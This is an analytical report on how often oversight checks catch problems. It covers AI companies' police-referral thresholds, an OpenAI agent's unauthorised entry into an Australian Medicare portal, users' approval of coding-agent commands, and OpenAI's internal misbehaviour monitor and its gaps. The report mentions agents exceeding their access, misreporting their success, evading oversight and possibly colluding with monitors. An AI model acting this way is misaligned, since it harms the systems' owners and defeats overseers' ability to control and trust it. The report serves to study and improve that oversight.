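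According to the letter, the work with these experts took place "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed its criteria before the shooting. If so, the new criteria did not help because the company had already closed this case under the old ones. Michigan's unemployment agency found most of its wrong fraud findings by reopening files that nobody had appealed, and OpenAI could have reopened its borderline cases too. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police, as Osman (2026) reported in March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published the result.

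O'Leary's claim is also hard to assess because it concerns a single case whose outcome everyone knew. After eight deaths, few people would decide that the shooter's messages did not deserve a referral. In a fairer test, reviewers who do not know the outcomes would judge a mix of such cases and flagged conversations that led to nothing, with the names removed. This would also show how many harmless people reviewers refer to the police under the new rules.

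Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols by April and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its products. He opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September he ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

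### The allegation that managers overruled investigators

On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their main new allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the June messages to be a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it, but it does so "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use when they lack direct knowledge.

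OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia is also suing OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

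The dispute matters for liability and for how much looser criteria would help. They should help if managers and investigators read a strict threshold differently, but they would help less if executives overruled the people trained to assess threats, since the same executives could do so again. OpenAI could help clarify this by publishing how many referrals its investigators recommend each year and how many of those it makes.

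### How certain should a company be before it calls the police?

The main argument for a high threshold is that very few of the people who talk about violence intend any. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom write thrillers, study past attacks or say things in anger that they don't mean. After the shooting, The Standard reported that OpenAI has argued that alerting the authorities more widely could cause unintended harm. An unexpected police visit can frighten a family or go badly wrong with someone in a mental health crisis. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some it might have persuaded to get help. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not automatically referring users at risk of harming themselves, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

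Even accurate screening produces mostly false alarms when very few users are dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then keep 90% of the dangerous cases and clear 99% of the harmless ones, the company would refer 81 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones to the authorities. Roughly 12 of every 13 referrals would be mistaken.

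Supporters of a lower threshold can accept these numbers and still argue that the referrals are worth making, because a missed attack does far more harm than a needless visit. Let *p* be the probability that a user is planning an attack, *q* the probability that a referral would prevent it, *B* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless visit. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

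p × q × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (q × B + C)

If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless visit, and referring someone who is planning an attack prevents it one time in ten, the company should call the police whenever *p* is above about 1%. In the example above, *p* averages 7.5% among the people referred, so the 1,000 mistaken referrals would be justified. But if a referral prevents only one planned attack in 1,000, *p* has to exceed 50%. The right threshold depends heavily on what the police do with a warning, and the company may know very little about that. The formula assumes that one referral does not affect another. If officers receive a dozen useless warnings for each useful one, they may take the next one less seriously, as doctors do with drug alerts.

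Requiring the danger to be imminent creates a separate problem. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even reviewers who knew exactly what would happen could have concluded that the risk was credible but not imminent. The police have the most time to intervene when a plan is at an early stage, which is when a strict imminence test rules out a referral. OpenAI has relaxed the evidence it needs, but its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

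A company can also choose responses that do less harm if they are mistaken, which justifies using them when a threat is less likely to be real. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on hurting someone, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A parent can often find out more than a police officer could, and cause less alarm. But the alert reaches only families that have linked their accounts, and a parent may be among the victims, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter killed her mother first.

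Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the choice to companies. He told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the people who profit from them, and he favours a legal duty to report violent threats. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires services that store users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even one that is only likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent, but it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as such a service.

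### More than 200 referrals, out of an unknown number

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

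OpenAI could count cases at several stages of the process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, then trained staff read it in context and either dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. A small number of serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and some of these end in a referral.

| Stage or type of report | Period | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for possible violence | | None |
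| Flagged accounts read by staff | | None |
| Cases investigated in depth | | None |
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Arrests, charges or other outcomes | | No total |
| Emergency requests for data from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and are easy to confuse with referrals. In an emergency request, the authorities already suspect a danger and ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Child-safety reports go to a US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. Allowing for the different periods, OpenAI files roughly 300 of them for every violence referral. Child sexual abuse material may be more common than credible threats, but US law also requires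 companies to report it once they know of it, whether or not anyone is in imminent danger.

Dividing 200 referrals by the number of flagged accounts would show how selective the reviewers are, but not the activation rate, which requires the number of dangerous users, including those nobody flagged. After each attack, investigators could instead ask the main AI companies whether the attacker had an account, whether the company had flagged it and what happened next. Tumbler Ridge would count as a flag without a referral. Florida's attorney general is already investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman is said to have consulted ChatGPT. This method would miss attacks that a referral prevented, so it would make the check look less effective than it is.

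OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites news reports about two cases. One is a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involves a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and is barred from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's replies. Seeing those replies would help a court judge whether the referral may have saved the child's life or led to the detention of an innocent man.

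OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the counts missing from the table.

### Three months to report a break-in

In the Australian case, OpenAI's own agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. It made the server run its instructions without a private account or password. The Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

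Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it while reviewing earlier activity | about 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
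| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A detailed account is more useful to the agency, but an early warning lets it fix the vulnerability and preserve its own records while OpenAI is still investigating.

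About 70% of the delay before the email came from OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in. The company found it only because another incident in July had prompted a search through old activity. A reporting rule cannot make a company disclose an incident it has not found.

The warning also went to a public inbox, which Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency then took four more days to involve cybersecurity specialists. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police for urgent referrals. A similar arrangement with national cybersecurity agencies would have let the warning bypass that inbox.

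### Legal duties to report AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

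- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), if it leads to death or injury
- a loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

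The Medicare break-in probably does not fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI. A user's violent messages are not a critical safety incident either, so SB 53 would not have required a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case even if it had been in force in June 2025.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary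 code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. Developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have a separate duty to report to national authorities. That duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems.

Even if a law like California's had covered the break-in, its 15-day deadline would have made only a modest difference. Counted from mid-August, it would have required OpenAI to report by about 30 August, 11 days earlier than it did. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by about 25 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the two months before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

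Neither the Californian office nor the EU's AI Office appears to have published how many incident reports it has received. California's office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Serious incidents could be common even if few are reported, because companies may overlook them or, like some US hospitals, misread the reporting rules. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, the authorities could collect incidents that came to light through the press, court cases or the victims, decide which ones companies should have reported, and check how many of those the companies did report.

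## Human review of AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. People can check its actions at two points. The user who set the task may have to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Afterwards, a second model may read the record of the agent's actions and pass anything suspicious to a reviewer at the company. Anthropic has measured how often people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it, and the rate is low. The published figures on later review mostly concern the software that decides what reviewers see, so they provide little information about the reviewers themselves.

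### Why users approve almost everything

In its original default mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mistake this might catch. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. To catch the mistake, a user would have to check whose job it was before approving the deletion.

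Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve requests without reading them, though it accepts that most requests are probably harmless.

If most requests are harmless, careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions, and there was a severe case of it evading oversight in about 2%. If each of these sessions contained one request that the user should have refused, and the average session had 50 requests, then even if no session had both problems, users should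 have refused only one request in 1,250. A user who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse nearly 40 times as many, so on these assumptions they refuse most of them for some other reason, such as wanting a different approach.

A user can refuse more requests than necessary and still approve a dangerous one. Suppose one of 1,250 requests is dangerous. A user who refuses it and 37 others has the same approval rate as a user who refuses 38 at random, but the second user has only a 3% chance of catching the dangerous request. Someone has to look at the individual decisions to tell these users apart, as with doctors who override drug alerts.

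Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands, which is probably true. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because it isn't what they wanted.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a seeded test, which is much better evidence than the approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

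Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the user or the classifier caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
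| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two checks' mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human review would add very little to a safety case that relied on both checks.

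Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like the alert fatigue found among doctors, although testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start. If fatigue is the main cause, showing people only a few requests might help. Auto mode works somewhat like this, since it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

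The test has some weaknesses. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because people get more done with an agent that interrupts them less. But even if ordinary users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

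Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, finds it entirely believable that people stop reading the requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

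Data from real use agree with the seeded test but are less reliable. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and a model judged how serious the harm was.

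### Automatic approval and interruptions

Users can also turn off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them bypassed. If dangerous commands are equally common in those sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them when the requests are on, then users catch only about 10% overall.

The true share may be even lower, because many users have told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written such a rule. Nearly all of them had either allowed every command or written a rule broad enough to have almost the same effect. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands still go through the classifier.

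Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people automatically approve an agent's actions more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

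This is plausible, but the interruption rate is no better than the approval rate as a measure of errors caught. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Some corrections may have prevented serious harm, but these categories do not show how many. The comparison may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent, since people who reach 750 sessions may have supervised it differently from the beginning.

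Interrupting works best when the user can undo what the agent has already done. A programmer can usually restore an edited file, but cannot recall an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, perhaps because it is hard to approve every step of a long task.

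These figures favour reserving human approval for a few consequential actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in its earlier article that auto mode could be worse for someone who actually examines every request, though the later test suggests that such people are rare.

### What OpenAI's counts show

A company reviewer checks an agent's actions after they happen. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, explains that one of OpenAI's models reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the model rates the severity of anything suspicious. Alerts go to OpenAI's safety and security teams.

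OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and read tens of millions of session records in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to people for review. Many of these conversations came from tests by OpenAI's red team. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as sustained scheming by a model. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the same alert counts and OpenAI's statement that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported separately.

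OpenAI's figures show that the monitor ran on a very large scale and raised roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read. It also found incidents that employees had not reported.

The counts do not show what share of misbehaviour reached a reviewer. Deliberate tests could have provided an estimate, because the red team knew what it had planted. If 600 alerts came from 650 planted cases, the monitor caught about 92% of them, but if they came from 6,000, it missed 90%. But the March figures include neither the number of tests nor the exact number of alerts they produced.

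Frequent tests could also make reviewers too quick to assume that an alert came from a colleague's test. OpenAI could check for this by recording how reviewers classify each alert before they learn its source.

The number of alerts also depends on what the monitor counts as moderate. OpenAI calls some kinds of misbehaviour common, meaning they affect less than 1% of traffic. One is giving the user a false account of what the agent did. If that happened in only 0.1% of 20 million sessions, there would be 20,000 cases, 20 times the number of moderate alerts, so the monitor would have rated most of them too minor for a person to see. That may be right for an agent that wrongly says it has finished a small task, but somebody would have to read a sample of the low-rated cases to know whether the monitor had underestimated any.

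The absence of top-level alerts could mean that no serious scheming occurred, or that the monitor missed it or rated it as moderate. The monitor is itself an OpenAI model, so it might share a blind spot with the agents it watches. OpenAI planned to test whether a monitor might collude with an agent. It also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

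Employees' reports are a limited test of the monitor because people mostly report what they notice. Hospital staff reported falls far more reliably than catheter infections, so a monitor that missed nearly all the infections could still have matched their reports. OpenAI's employees may likewise report an agent that deletes their files but overlook one that subtly weakens an experiment. Agreement on five cases is also much weaker evidence than agreement on 500.

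Coverage was also less complete outside the traffic OpenAI counted in March. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the company's current system, which has several layers of automated checks followed by a human response.

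### The figures GovAI asks for

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from a fellowship at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders cannot judge how well this kind of monitoring works from what companies publish. It examines OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies it found to have published anything on the subject. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these records, but not how often the flagged records got through the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI relied on the claim about employees' reports, which GovAI considers weak for the reason given above.

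Anthropic's auto mode shows how much a later filter can change the result. Unlike the monitors GovAI studied, it blocks actions before they happen, but it also has two stages. A fast classifier flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one rechecks the flagged actions to remove false alarms. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The fast stage missed 6.6% of them, while the full process missed 17%. The second stage also reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. A company that published only the fast stage's miss rate would overstate how well its full process catches such actions.

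With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, the full process missed 5.7%. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that invented cases can be easier to catch than real ones.

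GovAI asks companies to publish four figures:

- the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the process sends to a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about, since otherwise the second and third figures would mean little. OpenAI's monitor, for example, achieved a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to covertly sabotage the company's code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was unrealistically easy in many ways.

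The first three figures would measure coverage, trigger and judgement, but not remedy. The Tumbler Ridge referral stalled at the remedy stage, after staff had raised the case with managers. Companies should therefore also report how often an escalation leads them to stop an agent, repair the damage or warn someone outside the company.

### Later reports and outside evaluators

Coverage is the easiest of these figures to find. OpenAI published a coverage figure in March, METR gave a less favourable estimate in October, and Anthropic included a figure in its February risk report. Anthropic's report did not include a figure for what reviewers escalate, because the company had not yet evaluated the investigations that follow an alert.

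OpenAI's 30-minute figure measures how quickly the monitor rates a session, which is only part of the time to detection. If the monitor misses an attack, detection may take far longer, as it did with the Medicare break-in. A useful figure would measure the time from the harmful action until a person recognises it, and would include incidents discovered in other ways.

OpenAI's October report covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current internal traffic. Its newest report, *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), covers the monitoring of models used inside the company. Tests with simulated attacks can provide GovAI's second and third figures if OpenAI follows each attack until a person sees it and records what that person does. Audits of real traffic, if they include sessions the monitor did not flag, can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought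 to simulate. Even high detection rates for the monitor alone would not answer GovAI's main criticism.

Companies may have good reasons not to publish every detail, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone get past it. Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems could examine these details privately. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators test six claims about a company's monitoring, including that it covers every internal use of agents, that it would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors can be trusted. The proposal is part of a series from Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot of such evaluations with OpenAI. The evaluators could plant test cases without warning the reviewers, follow each one until somebody escalates or dismisses it, and publish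 the totals while keeping the records private.

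## How to estimate how often a check acts

Most organisations know how often a check acts but not how many errors it should have acted on. They can estimate the number of errors from routine counts, but usually only to within a wide range. A random sample, overlapping reports or planted errors can narrow that range if certain assumptions hold.

### Bounds from routine counts

Suppose a service makes 10,000 adverse decisions in a year. People contest 500 of them, and the service reverses 300. If its reviewers are always right, the 300 were errors and the 200 they upheld were not. Nobody has looked at the other 9,500 decisions, which could contain any number of errors from zero to 9,500. With D decisions, A contested and R reversed, the activation rate is therefore at least

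R ÷ (R + D − A)

and at most 100%. In the example, this is a range from 3% to 100%.

The lower bound rises if we make the plausible assumption that people are at least as likely to contest a wrong decision as a correct one. The uncontested decisions are then wrong no more often than the contested ones, 60% of which were errors. That means there are at most 6,000 errors, so the activation rate is at least 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5%. This lower bound equals the appeal rate, A ÷ D.

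An estimate of the error rate from another source can narrow the range at both ends. If between 1,000 and 2,000 of the decisions are wrong, the activation rate is between 15% and 30%. But if reviewers sometimes reverse a correct decision, perhaps to avoid an argument, they may have corrected well under 300 errors, and the lower bounds no longer hold.

### Contested cases are not typical

Legal scholars have long studied which disputes people pursue. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each dispute has a position on a line, depending on how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides estimate this position with some error and work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

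P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) ÷ J

where C is what a trial costs the two sides together, S is what a settlement costs them, and J is the damages. If a trial costs $20,000 more than settling and the damages are $100,000, the estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Klerman and Lee show in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* why close cases are more likely to go to trial. A plaintiff who places the case exactly at the legal standard estimates a 50% chance of winning, while a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. They differ by 34 points and go to trial. If their estimates are instead two and three standard deviations below the standard, they put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

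The model is best known for predicting that plaintiffs win about half of all trials if both sides predict outcomes accurately and have equal stakes. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that this follows from Priest and Klein's assumptions, but nearly all studies of actual trials find a different win rate. The overturn rates in the earlier sections, from 34% at the Australian tribunal to 95% for nursing facilities, do not cluster around 50% either.

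The more basic claim, that contested cases are atypical, has held up better. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, 10% of the medical malpractice claims that experts judged to involve an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so the cases that went to trial were weaker than average. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, they were stronger than average. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that went to trial, but only 37% in cases that the parties had tried to settle. In New York, trial awards were so similar to settlements that selection may have been small or absent, though *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) shows that models with selection can also explain those data.

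An agency or a platform rarely bargains with the people who appeal, so selection there depends mostly on who notices an error and thinks an appeal is worth the trouble. Let k be the number of times likelier people are to contest a wrong decision than a correct one. Then

odds that a decision is wrong = odds that a contested decision is wrong ÷ k

In the example, reviewers reversed 300 contested decisions and upheld 200, so the odds for contested decisions are 1.5.

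| k | Estimated errors in 10,000 decisions | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 4% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 5% |
| 5 | 2,308 | 13% |
| 20 | 698 | 43% |

The same appeal figures fit all four rows. In Michigan, k was about 4.5, but nobody could have calculated this without the later mass review.

Priest and Klein went further and argued that win rates can't be used to infer anything about the law or the quality of cases. Klerman and Lee think this is largely false, because comparing win rates over time or between judges can still be informative. Similarly, a sudden rise in an overturn rate is a good reason to look for a new fault, even if the rate's level is a poor measure of the number of errors.

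### Random samples and fallible reviewers

An independent sample removes the need to guess k. Suppose experts review a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 decisions and find 40 errors. The service had already reversed 12 of those errors, so the activation rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. The interval is wide because the rate is calculated from only the 40 errors rather than all 400 decisions.

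The service can narrow the interval by using its complete list of reversals. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, combine a list of known cases with a random sample in this way. They used it to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, from routine reports and a random sample of 200 patients' records. Applied to the example, the method is:

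total errors = errors already corrected + share wrong in the rest of the sample × decisions not yet corrected

= 300 + (28 ÷ 388) × 9,700 = 1,000

The estimate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to roughly 23% to 40%. The list of reversals doesn't need to be representative, provided it contains only real errors and the sample is random. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) recommends drawing the sample at the end of the period, so that being selected can't affect whether someone comes forward. For appeals, this means waiting until the deadline has passed.

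Experts also make mistakes. Their sensitivity is the share of errors they recognise, and their specificity is the share of correct decisions they accept as correct. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening adjusts for both:

true error rate = (share judged wrong + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If experts judge 10% of decisions wrong, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the true error rate is 6.7%. With 99% specificity, it is 11.4%. Raising specificity by four percentage points therefore lowers the estimated activation rate from 45% to 26%. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can account for much of what experts judge wrong.

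*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI models that judge other models' answers, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set of answers that people have also judged. In one example, a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones needs about 200 human-judged answers for an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many other answers it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and the interval is about five times as wide as with a denominator of 1. According to the same paper, a judge may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, so using the same correction for both can bias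 the comparison.

### Two overlapping sources

The correction needs some cases with known answers, which may not exist. Capture-recapture instead uses the overlap between two imperfect searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂ and both find m of them, then

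total errors ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common, so together they flagged 16. The formula estimates a total of about 17, so they apparently missed only about one, provided their searches were independent.

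Suppose an AI monitor finds 60 cases of misbehaviour, employees report 40, and 24 cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, so the monitor seems to catch 60%. Now suppose there were 200 cases, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. The monitor found 60 of the obvious cases, employees independently noticed 40 of the obvious cases, and both missed everything subtle. The counts would be the same, but the monitor would have caught only 30%.

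Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the assumption of independence with a range. They measure dependence by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the sources are independent and higher if they tend to find the same cases. With two sources,

cases missed by both = odds ratio × found only by the first × found only by the second ÷ found by both

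In the example, the monitor alone found 36 cases and employees alone found 16. An odds ratio of 1 gives 24 cases that both missed, and an odds ratio of 5 gives 120. If any odds ratio from 1 to 5 is plausible, there were between 100 and 196 cases in total, and the monitor caught between 31% and 60% of them.

Such dependence is common. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also have to report it to other registers, so a case missing from one list is likely to be missing from another. The review recommends using at least three sources, which help to detect dependence, but found only one study that did. A little dependence may not matter much. In an analysis of casualty lists, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) found that the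 estimated death toll barely changed with a small amount of positive dependence but rose under stronger dependence.

In an extreme example, OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every case employees reported. Capture-recapture then estimates that the monitor missed zero cases, so the estimated total equals the monitor's own count. The odds ratio can't correct this, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

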